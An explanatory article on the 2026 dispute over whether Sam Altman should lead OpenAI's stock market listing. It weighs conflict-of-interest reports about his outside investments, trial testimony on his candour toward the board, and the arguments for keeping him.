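# The 2026 dispute over whether Sam Altman should lead OpenAI's stock market listing

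## What was reported in April 2026

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public on a stock exchange, and a dispute began over whether Altman was the right person to lead it. The dispute was mostly about his private fortune. Altman has stakes in hundreds of startups, some of which do business with OpenAI, but no direct stake in OpenAI. He kept his job through the summer, but the listing was delayed. In September, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that Altman thought it an "ill-advised moment to go public".

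The doubts became public on 16 April 2026, when the Wall Street Journal published Berber Jin and Kate Clark's *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line Between OpenAI's Interests and His Own*. Jin and Clark wrote that some OpenAI shareholders had begun to ask privately whether Altman should lead the company through a listing, which it hoped to complete that year at a valuation of about $850 billion. These shareholders had also suggested replacing him with Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board and a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. In the same article, OpenAI's leaders and largest investors said they supported Altman and credited him with the company's success, and Taylor gave a statement in his favour.

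Most of the Journal report is about Altman's investments rather than the shareholders. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) summarised the main cases. Altman had proposed that OpenAI put roughly $500 million into Helion, a nuclear fusion startup in which he is a large investor. He had approached the rocket maker Stoke Space about a tie-up while his family office, Hydrazine, held a stake in it. OpenAI had also backed Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup he helped found.

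The support for these claims varies a good deal. Jin and Clark got some from named sources and others from unnamed ones. Oninvest's *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO*, a second summary, helps show which are which.

| Claim in the Journal report | What it rested on |
| --- | --- |
| Some shareholders doubt Altman and have floated Taylor | "People familiar with the matter" |
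| Altman has a stake in Stoke Space through Hydrazine | "People familiar with the matter" |
| Altman asked the Japanese investor SoftBank to put money into Helion | One person familiar with the discussions |
| The Helion proposal worried some OpenAI employees | Unnamed sources |
| Some directors did not know of the Stoke Space talks | Unnamed sources |
| Altman owns no shares in Merge Labs | Altman's spokesman |
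| Taylor considers Altman "uniquely qualified" | Taylor's own statement |
| Altman was "zero percent" excited to run a public company | His own words on a podcast in December 2025 |

The claim in the first row made the headlines but has the least supporting detail. Jin and Clark did not say how many shareholders had doubts or how much of OpenAI they owned, and did not report that anyone had put a proposal to the board. Their wording would fit two small funds as well as a bloc with a tenth of the stock. "People familiar with the matter" could mean the doubting shareholders themselves or people who had only heard about them. In the remarks the Journal quoted, Taylor praised Altman and neither confirmed nor denied that any shareholder wanted him out.

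The Helion claims are easier to check because they included sums, valuations and a named counterparty, which a later document could confirm or refute. Three weeks after the article appeared, the House Oversight Committee (2026) repeated several of the claims in a letter to Altman about conflicts of interest. The letter is weak corroboration because its footnotes trace the Helion proposal to Jin and Clark, so it adds no second source on that point. It does not mention the shareholders' doubts.

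Other outlets condensed the story, mostly with care. The Decoder's *Some OpenAI shareholders reportedly question whether Altman can steer the company* kept both the qualifier "some" and Taylor's endorsement. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Investors Aren't Sure Sam Altman Is the Guy* went further than the Journal, calling Taylor the "current favorite" and implying that the board was looking for someone else. It also opened by wrongly stating that OpenAI's shareholders had fired Altman once before. In its notice of 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) attributed that decision to the directors of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that governed all of the organisation's activities. Altman soon returned as chief executive. The mistake matters in 2026 because a nonprofit still controls the business through its power over the board, and shareholders who lose faith in Altman cannot simply vote him out.

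### From a nonprofit to an $852 billion company

That arrangement is unusual for a company preparing to go public, and it comes from OpenAI's origins. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the organisation began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. It set up a for-profit arm in 2019, the year Altman became chief executive.

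On 28 October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its nonprofit and its business. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, this kind of company must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of everyone with a stake in it, while a conventional corporation has no such duty. The foundation kept control of OpenAI Group and took ordinary equity in it, so it gains or loses in proportion with the other stockholders. Microsoft received the other large stake, 27%, and may use OpenAI's technology through 2032, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*. In a listing, the public would buy shares in OpenAI Group.

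OpenAI's nonprofit past also explains Altman's odd financial position. He never received direct equity in the company, and his salary in 2024 was $66,000. His money is in other companies, most of them private, and outsiders can see little of it. Mark Zuckerberg's wealth, by contrast, is largely in Meta shares, and public filings often disclose such holdings.

The figure of about $850 billion matches the price that private investors had just paid. OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March that it had closed a $122 billion funding round at a "post-money" valuation of $852 billion, which means the value of the company including the new cash. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists earlier valuations of $157 billion in October 2024, $300 billion in March 2025 and $730 billion in February 2026, the last of which excludes the new money. The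 $852 billion is the sum of that $730 billion and the $122 billion raised, so investors had not marked up the existing business between February and the end of March. The valuation had more than doubled in the eleven months before February.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion as part of the round, but $35 billion of that would arrive only if OpenAI went public or reached a technological milestone. OpenAI therefore had a reason to list beyond the money the listing itself would raise.

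The phrase "some shareholders" could refer to many kinds of investor. In the same round, Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and SoftBank together promised $110 billion of the $122 billion. The rest came from many funds and, for the first time, from individuals, who put in more than $3 billion through their banks. An OpenAI shareholder in April 2026 could be Microsoft, a university endowment manager or a wealthy client of a private bank. Dozens of smaller investors could have had doubts about Altman even if the largest all backed him, as the Journal reported they did. The Journal report appeared sixteen days after the round closed, so many investors had only recently committed money to a company led by Altman.

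### What going public would change for a chief executive

A private company can choose most of what it tells outsiders, but before selling shares to the American public it must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, usually on Form S-1. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains the process. Most of the S-1 is a prospectus, which investors use to decide whether to buy. The company must describe its business and finances, the risks it faces, its significant lawsuits, and its directors and executives in the prospectus. SEC staff review the draft and send comments, which often lead to revisions. Their clearance does not mean that the disclosures are complete or that the shares are a good buy, and the company and the others who prepared the document remain responsible for its accuracy.

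A company can first file confidentially, which starts the SEC's review before the public can see the filing. OpenAI did so later in 2026, as Rogelberg reported in *Sam Altman was '0%' excited to be a CEO*.

After the sale, a listed company publishes financial statements every quarter and every year. The SEC lets "emerging growth companies", generally those with less than $1.235 billion in annual revenue, disclose less about executive pay and skip the advisory votes in which shareholders approve or reject it. OpenAI said in March that it was taking in $2 billion a month, far too much to qualify. It would need to include three years of audited accounts in its prospectus and give shareholders an advisory vote on executive pay, including Altman's. On the latest figures, he earns less than many of OpenAI's junior engineers and owns none of its stock directly.

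As head of a public company, Altman would face customary expectations as well as legal ones. Jin and Clark noted that boards of public companies typically bar their top executives from taking significant stakes in outside ventures and pay them partly in company shares, so that the executives do well when the company does. In April 2026, Altman had significant stakes in outside ventures and was not paid in OpenAI shares.

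Existing shareholders have a financial reason to care about this before the listing as well as after it. Early investors often treat an IPO as their chance to cash out, but most sign a lock-up agreement that bars them from selling their shares for a set period, typically 180 days. If an embarrassing disclosure about the chief executive came out in those months, they would be unable to sell as the price fell. Jin and Clark did not report that the doubting shareholders reasoned this way, but the worry would be sensible even for an investor who thought Altman had run the company brilliantly.

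### Conflicts of interest in a simple case

Three terms recur throughout the dispute and are easiest to explain with an invented example. Suppose Ana runs a chain of bakeries owned by other people and also owns a third of a flour mill. The chain needs a new flour supplier.

Ana now has a conflict of interest because she decides for the chain and could gain personally from what she decides. If the chain pays the mill too much, the chain's owners lose money and Ana may gain. The conflict exists even if she has done nothing wrong. The mill might sell the best flour in the region at the lowest price, in which case the chain should buy from it.

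If the chain signs a contract with the mill, that contract is a related-party transaction, which is a deal between a company and one of its directors, officers or large owners, or with a business in which such a person has an interest. American law permits these deals but requires listed companies to disclose the larger ones. The eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons* generally requires a company to report any transaction above $120,000 in which such a person has a material interest, including the person's name and the approximate sums. The rule also covers close relatives, so Ana could not avoid it by putting the mill in her husband's name.

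Recusal is the usual remedy. Ana steps out of the decision, and colleagues with no stake in the mill compare the offers and choose.

How much recusal achieves depends on what happened before Ana left the room. She may have suggested the mill herself, or the colleagues who choose in her absence may report to her the rest of the year and know which answer she would like. In either case, she may still influence the decision without a formal vote. The two sides disagree about much the same issue in the Helion case. Altman took no part in OpenAI's formal decision, according to Business Today's summary, but he had proposed that OpenAI invest. OpenAI declined.

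### The other people involved

Altman ran Y Combinator, which funds and coaches very young startups, before coming to OpenAI, and he built much of his portfolio during that time. Taylor's career has been in large technology companies. Besides his time at Salesforce, he co-created Google Maps, was Facebook's chief technology officer, and chaired Twitter's board before Elon Musk bought the company.

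Three other executives matter to the argument. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, was running its daily operations by August 2026 while Altman remained chief executive, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman*. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, reportedly believed the company was not ready to list in 2026, whereas Altman wanted to list as early as the fourth quarter. Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* relayed that account from The Information, a technology news site. Fidji Simo ran OpenAI's products until she went on medical leave in April, the month of the Journal report, and had left her post by late August.

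Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later broke with it, sued Altman, the company and others, alleging that they had abandoned its nonprofit purpose. Outlook Business reported that OpenAI said it needed its current structure to pay for expensive research. The trial took place in Oakland in April and May 2026, and a document made public there gave a value for Altman's holdings in nine companies that had dealings with OpenAI.

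## The case for a different chief executive

The shareholders who doubted Altman in April 2026 did not explain their reasons publicly, so readers have to piece their argument together from the Journal report and from people who have criticised Altman under their own names. The argument has four premises: most of his wealth lies outside OpenAI, where outsiders cannot easily see it; directors have had trouble telling whether a deal served OpenAI or him; his attention is divided; and he does not want to run a listed company.

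These premises alone do not justify replacing him, because a board can deal with hidden investments and conflicted deals through disclosure and recusal. But both remedies depend on him being truthful with directors, because he is often the only person who knows everything he owns and everyone he has been talking to. If directors cannot rely on him for that, disclosure rules will not help much, and a new chief executive might. The case for replacing him is therefore strongest when it concerns his candour, which is why a dispute over recent deals keeps returning to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired him.

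### Who holds each premise

Altman has confirmed part of the first premise. He has said repeatedly that he holds no direct equity in OpenAI, and at the Musk trial he confirmed an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The Journal also reported, according to Business Today's summary, that he had pledged startup shares as collateral for a JPMorgan credit line and used the money to invest in more companies. Loans of this kind usually let the bank ask for more collateral if the pledged shares lose value. If this one does, Altman has a reason to care what his startups are worth even before he sells any shares, and a contract with OpenAI can change their value.

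The named supporters of the second premise are former directors describing the period before Altman's firing. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified that she found a proposed energy agreement with Helion "super out of left field" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). She was uneasy even though Altman and Brockman had disclosed their interests in Helion to the board and did not vote. Her impartiality is open to question because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. The only evidence about the present board is the anonymous claim about Stoke Space.

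There is less evidence that Altman's attention was divided. When Simo went on medical leave in April 2026, she named four executives to cover her duties, and Altman was not one of them, Business Today reported. OpenAI said he was concentrating on research, fundraising and securing computing capacity. Those are large jobs at a company that needs so much money and hardware, and delegating products does not necessarily mean neglecting them. By August, Parekh was describing Brockman as taking on more responsibility with every executive departure. A doubter could take this as proof that Altman had already stepped back, but it also means that somebody was running the company day to day, which weakens the complaint that Altman's outside interests left OpenAI short of management.

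The fourth premise rests on Altman's own words, but only unnamed shareholders have argued that the premises together are a reason to replace him before a listing. Musk did openly demand Altman's removal in his lawsuit, but Musk runs a competing AI company.

### "Zero percent"

"Am I excited to be a public company CEO? 0%," Altman said on the Big Technology Podcast in December 2025, as quoted in *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO* (Rogelberg, 2025). He then said that he was excited in some ways for OpenAI to be a public company, but that in some ways it would be "really annoying".

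The rest of the passage is mostly about why a listing might be good or unavoidable. Altman liked the idea of public investors sharing in the value OpenAI created. He said the company needed a lot of capital and would at some point "cross all of the shareholder limits", meaning the numbers of shareholders above which an American company must report publicly even if it has not listed. He also said he did not know if OpenAI would go public in 2026.

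So Altman was unenthusiastic about running a public company but fairly positive about the listing. His admission is weaker than it sounds, since plenty of founders dislike quarterly reporting and do it competently. It also seems at odds with the later report that he was keener than Friar to list in 2026.

His later statements give the doubters somewhat more support. When OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026, it said that a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company, Rogelberg reported. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and gave the work still needed on safety and alignment as a reason, according to Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. A month later Vanity Fair asked him what would happen if OpenAI's share price dropped. He replied, "Then it falls," and said the price would come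 second to the company's mission, according to Dina (2026) in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*. An investor who mainly wants the price to rise might therefore prefer a different chief executive. But OpenAI Group's legal form would oblige any successor to weigh the mission against the share price too.

### The firing of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board announced Altman's removal as chief executive and as a director. Four directors remained: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They wrote that a review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no example. In the same notice OpenAI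 named Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but said he would keep his other role. Brockman quit within hours (Fortune, 2023).

Altman's removal lasted five days. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, and the board replaced Murati with another interim chief, Emmett Shear. Microsoft drew up plans to hire Altman and his colleagues. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later denied under oath that he had demanded Altman's return. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) covered testimony in which Sutskever confirmed that the remaining directors had met Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's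 leadership. Sutskever changed sides, signed the letter and voted to reinstate Altman. Toner and McCauley left the board.

The revolt is good evidence that removing Altman abruptly could wreck the company. It is little help in judging whether the directors were right about his candour, because they had told the staff almost nothing about their reasons.

Some of those reasons came out later. According to the Journal, in Business Today's summary, directors who voted to remove Altman felt that without proper disclosure of his startup holdings they could not work out how he might gain from deals he was making for OpenAI. Toner went on the record in May 2024, on the TED AI Show podcast. Meyer (2024), in *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*, listed her main charges:

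- OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 without warning its own board.
- Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund carrying the company's name, while he was claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI.
- On several occasions he gave directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

The charge about the fund bears most directly on the 2026 dispute, because it concerns an undisclosed interest and a named director made it. But Toner's charge, as Meyer reported it, is about ownership, and a person can legally own a fund without being entitled to its profits. Altman had also given up control of the fund in April 2024, the month before she spoke.

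OpenAI replied that it was disappointed in Toner for revisiting the subject. It cited an outside review, which had concluded that the firing was not based on worries about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers and partners. That list does not include Toner's complaint, which was about what Altman told the directors.

### Testimony about Altman's candour

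Before the Musk trial, most of these claims came from podcasts and leaks. In May 2026, former directors and executives repeated and expanded on them under oath. The jury was considering whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. It did not have to decide whether Altman was fit to run the company, but Musk's lawyers still examined Altman's honesty at length.

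The former directors testified about what information reached the board. Toner said there had been "no one single cause" for the firing but a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). McCauley put it more strongly in a deposition reported by the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, and she described repeated crises stemming from Altman's conduct. She also said that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board, as reported in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Zilis supported the ChatGPT account, saying the board had voiced "extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance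 of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

Wang recorded that Altman told the directors there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." Even if he did not intend to deceive them, the directors could still have been badly informed, in which case stricter reporting rules would be a more obvious remedy than dismissal.

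Executives accused Altman of dishonesty. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board, which he had earlier said was 52 pages long, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Reuters reported that Sutskever spent about a year gathering the evidence, while Wang reported that he gathered it over months, after worrying for about a year. Wang's account fits better with Sutskever's statement that he prepared the memo at the board's request. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", and that he was at times deceptive with her.

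Murati also said that before the release of a new model, Altman told her OpenAI's legal department considered a review by the company's safety board unnecessary. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "No". She had compared his account with that of Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and found that they did not match. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, she called this a "misalignment" between the two men, a milder description than her "No" suggested.

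Altman mostly denied these accusations in general terms, and said he was not aware of some of the specific ones. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, began his cross-examination by asking if Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. Asked if business associates had called him a liar, he said, "I have heard people say that." Ruwitch (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* that when Molo asked if he always told the truth, Altman said, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not." Most honest people would have to give the same answer. Molo then asked whether he had misled people in business. Hairsine (2026) reported in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* that Altman first called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and, when Molo pressed him, said "I do not think so".

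Hairsine also reported that Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who considered Altman untrustworthy. The seven probably did not all reach that view independently. Toner said that the process that led to Altman's firing started when Sutskever came to her with his concerns, and that he and Murati supplied the documents behind it. Much of what the directors believed about Altman's treatment of executives therefore came from two people. But the directors knew first-hand what he had not told them about ChatGPT and the startup fund.

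The witnesses have interests of their own. Sutskever and Murati have both founded AI startups since leaving OpenAI, though Sutskever valued his remaining OpenAI stake at about $7 billion, so he stood to lose a lot by damaging the company. Neither was consistent about removing Altman. Sutskever voted to fire him, then backed his return, he said, to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, but *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports that she had privately supported the board's initial decision. This complicates the doubters' case, because the two executives with the most detailed complaints both say they feared that week that firing him would break the company.

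### The New Yorker investigation

The most extensive press account of these complaints, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker article "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", appeared on 6 April 2026, ten days before the Journal report. It runs to 16,000 words, according to Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. Farrow said that he had worked on it for a year and a half and that the two reporters had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

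Farrow and Marantz drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. They described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Altman responded in a blog post, AI Directory reported, and five weeks later he denied under oath that he had tried to deceive anyone on the board.

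Amodei's memos add complaints from someone who took no part in the 2023 firing and had left OpenAI well before it. He also heads OpenAI's closest competitor, so a sceptical reader will want to see the documents themselves and not only his opinion of Altman. Sutskever's memo should count as one piece of evidence, even though the New Yorker published material from it in April and he testified about it in May.

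A long article examined whether OpenAI's chief executive could be trusted, and within two weeks the Journal reported that some shareholders were discussing a successor. The article may have contributed to those discussions, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Grounds for removal and grounds for disclosure

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from that person. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board could not tolerate this even if the model turned out to be safe, the Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was giving an opinion on assumed facts. The standard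 he described is still reasonable, and hard to dispute for a company whose mission is to make AI safe and beneficial.

Most of the doubters' evidence does not justify replacing Altman. His large private portfolio, credit line secured on startup shares and lack of OpenAI equity are reasons to make him disclose more, sell some holdings or take part of his pay in stock. His omission about the startup fund was serious if Toner is right, but he gave up control of the fund two years before the dispute. If his attention is the problem, the board can limit his outside work. If he does not want to run a listed company, that is a reason to plan an orderly succession, which need not happen before the listing.

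The conduct that Murati and McCauley described in their testimony on Altman's candour would justify removing him if it was deliberate and continued, but nearly all of it dates from before November 2023. Altman has since worked under a new board with an audit committee and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy. The strongest ground for replacing him in 2026 would be proof that he had hidden an interest from that committee or given the current directors a false account of a deal.

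If Altman was pursuing a takeover of a company in which his family office held shares, and had told no director about those shares, the doubters would have a case that more disclosure to the public could not answer. The closest thing to evidence of this is a claim by unnamed sources that some directors did not know about the Stoke Space talks. Even if that is true, the audit committee may have known, or the talks may have been too preliminary to bring to anyone.

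## The case for keeping Altman

Some of Altman's defenders answer the conflict-of-interest charge by saying that he steps out of decisions in which he has an interest, or that his critics want to damage OpenAI. More often, defenders argue that he is too valuable to the company to replace, which could be true even if the conflicts are real.

### Taylor's endorsement

In his statement to the Journal, Taylor said he saw every day why Altman was "so uniquely qualified to be leading this company". Taylor sees far more than an outsider because he works with Altman directly and, as chairman, can question other executives and ask what the audit committee has found.

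But he had little choice about what to say. Expressing doubts about his chief executive before an $850 billion listing would have damaged it. The shareholders who doubted Altman had also named him as the successor, so criticism from him would have looked like a bid for the job. He would probably have issued a similar statement even if he had been quietly planning a succession.

In the remarks Jin and Clark quoted, Taylor also didn't address the shareholders' chief worry, which was Altman's investments. He praised Altman's qualifications instead. He would have answered their concern if he had said that the audit committee had examined the Helion and Stoke Space proposals and was satisfied.

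"Our fiduciary duty is to the mission, not to shareholders," Taylor told a conference in December 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI's chairman wrestles with the company's future* (2024). Since the 2025 reorganisation, OpenAI Group's directors have had to consider stockholders as well. If Taylor still puts the mission first, he could sincerely believe Altman is the right leader while giving little thought to what a new investor would want.

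Hairsine reported that Taylor testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 about a takeover offer from a consortium led by xAI, Musk's AI company. The consortium made the offer in February 2025, six months after Musk sued. Taylor said it surprised him because for-profit investors were trying to buy the nonprofit, which "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit". His testimony supports OpenAI's account of Musk's motives, but it doesn't show whether Altman is candid with his directors.

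Testimony from Jeremy Kolter, another current director, reflects better on Altman's management. Kolter is an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who joined the board in August 2024. "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety," he testified, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Because he was under oath, his words carry more weight than a press statement. But his view of the company's safety work doesn't show how much he knows about Altman's shares in a rocket maker.

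### The WilmerHale review

Altman's supporters can also point to an outside investigation. On 8 December 2023, about two weeks after his return, a special committee of OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine his firing. OpenAI says the firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The company announced the results in March 2024 and returned Altman to the board.

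WilmerHale found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. It criticised the directors for acting in a rush, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman later gave a similar account at trial, testifying that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further, according to The Verge (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

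Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that WilmerHale found the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Each side can use that conclusion. A board may have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive even when it is not obliged to, so those who doubted Altman in 2026 did not need to show that his removal was required.

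OpenAI released only a summary of WilmerHale's review. In the summary, WilmerHale accepted that the directors' public statement, including its line about candour, had accurately described their reasons. This establishes what the directors believed, but not whether they were right. The summary gives no examples of the disputed statements and makes no finding on whether Altman misled anyone. It also does not mention his outside investments, although OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy on the same day. The review ended in March 2024, so it could not have covered the deals that worried shareholders two years later.

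The board that received the findings had already taken Altman back. Its three members at the time were Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. D'Angelo's position is the strongest part of this evidence for Altman. He had helped to fire Altman in November, but in March Taylor announced that the directors had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. D'Angelo knew what the old board knew, had seen the findings, and no longer wanted Altman out. But he had also seen what happened to the company when Altman left, so he may have changed his mind about how much damage removing Altman would do, rather than about whether Altman was candid.

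### Investors and the money he raised

Large investors have backed Altman against OpenAI's board before. Within two days of his 2023 firing, Microsoft, Thrive Capital and Tiger Global Management were among the investors working to reinstate him, according to *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023). They also wanted to replace the board and were considering new directors, including Taylor.

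The chairman's praise, the WilmerHale review and the investors' support are less independent than they look. Investors who wanted Altman back considered Taylor for the board, and he then chaired the board whose committee commissioned the review. The chairman, the reviewers and the investors may still all have judged Altman correctly.

The large investors who backed Altman in the Journal report have the most to lose if he makes bad decisions, and they can probably get answers from the company that a small fund cannot. But many had just bought shares and hoped the public would soon pay more for them, so they had good reason to sound confident.

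Altman's supporters base their confidence on the money OpenAI has raised under him. In 2018, the year before he became chief executive, OpenAI tried to raise $100 million and got slightly less than $50 million, Lopatto and Field reported. By November 2023, Microsoft alone had committed at least $13 billion. SoftBank later negotiated a $40 billion investment, and the round that closed in March 2026 brought in $122 billion. Altman testified in May that OpenAI had raised about $175 billion in total.

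OpenAI's valuation rose even faster, from $20 billion in 2022, by Wang's account, to $852 billion in March 2026.

The nonprofit also gained, which matters to directors who put the mission first. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that the foundation had roughly $200 billion in assets. John Coates, a Harvard law professor and expert witness for OpenAI, said the nonprofit had turned $60 million into that sum and that such growth was "very rare", KTVU reported. When Molo suggested that OpenAI could have sought donations instead of commercial deals, Altman replied that he did not believe he could have got much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit by any route. However, much of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI Group, and that stake would lose value if investors lost faith in the company.

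It is hard to say how much of this is Altman's doing. He was chief executive throughout the rise, and persuading people to pay for computing power on this scale is clearly one of his talents. But investors were also eager to fund AI companies he did not run. In May 2026 Ortutay and O'Brien wrote that Anthropic and Musk's AI firm were moving towards listings expected to be among the largest ever. If Altman's $175 billion total includes the whole March round, that one deal supplied about 70% of it, and much of Amazon's share was still conditional.

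Altman's record is also in private fundraising, where a chief executive can win over a few very rich backers in person. After a listing, OpenAI would raise more money from people who would never meet him and would judge him largely by published accounts. He might be just as good at raising money from them, but the rounds so far do not show whether he is.

Altman's record doesn't disprove the conflict-of-interest charge, because a chief executive can raise $175 billion for a company and still steer some of its business towards his own startups. But it suggests that OpenAI would lose a lot by replacing him, which gives the board a reason to try milder remedies first.

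### The risk of losing the staff

Supporters also see the staff revolt of November 2023 as a warning against removing Altman. Murati repeated that warning in June 2026, when she told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he had not returned, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI would have “imploded” without Altman’s 2023 return, ex-CTO Mira Murati says* (2026). Her opinion is especially credible because she had challenged his honesty in testimony only weeks earlier and now runs a competing company. However, she argued at the same event that AI governance should not depend on any one person.

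Murati affected the revolt by working to bring Altman back while she was interim chief executive, which cannot have calmed the staff. Toner said in a deposition that Murati was watching which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on the conference, relays the remark. If Toner is right, the outcome depended partly on Murati's choices over a few days, and an interim leader who sided with the board might have kept more staff.

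A planned succession would be very different from Altman's firing in 2023. The old board gave almost no explanation, and Microsoft was ready to hire anyone who left. If directors announced a change months ahead, with Altman's agreement and a successor the staff already knew, employees would have much less reason to revolt. Many would also have a lot of money at stake. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that his holding was worth more than $50 million. Someone in his position would not want to wreck the company shortly before its shares became easier to sell.

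Altman's presence has not kept senior people from leaving one at a time. By September 2024, the staff's motto from the revolt, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", was ageing poorly, according to Fortune (2024). Sutskever had left by then, and Murati soon followed. Others left in 2026 before the planned listing, including Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, according to Capital's Romanian report *Plecări în lanț de la Open AI înainte de listarea la bursă*.

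Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported that three members of the founding team at Thinking Machines, Murati's startup, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. This is evidence in Altman's favour, because they had worked under both leaders and chose the company he ran. But they may have returned for OpenAI's computing power, its pay or their old colleagues, all of which would still be there under someone else.

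### Answers to the conflict charge

Altman gave the most direct answer himself. He testified that he was recused from related-party transactions and let the boards of the companies involved decide, Lopatto and Field reported. If he stays out even while a deal is only an idea, his holdings are much less of a danger to OpenAI. But doubters complain that he was promoting the Helion and Stoke Space deals before any board voted.

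Altman also explained his role in the OpenAI Startup Fund, the venture fund that Toner accused him of concealing from the board. He said he had never received any money from it. He said he had controlled it temporarily because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and giving control to any of the others would have had "adverse tax consequences". This is a specific and plausible reply to the suspicion that he was enriching himself, but it does not address Toner's complaint that he had not told the directors.

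A defender could go further and argue that Altman's investments are good for OpenAI. The company needs enormous amounts of electricity and computer chips, and a chief executive who has backed suppliers of both may spot shortages early and know whom to call. Altman has also been a shareholder in Helion since 2014, the year before OpenAI began, so he cannot have bought his first shares with the aim of selling power to OpenAI.

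The argument does not cover all of Altman's dealings. Stoke Space makes rockets, not chips or power. Jin and Clark also noted that neither Stoke Space nor Helion was a core business for OpenAI, which had recently told its employees to cut back on side projects. Even when a startup makes something OpenAI needs, someone without a stake still has to judge the deal.

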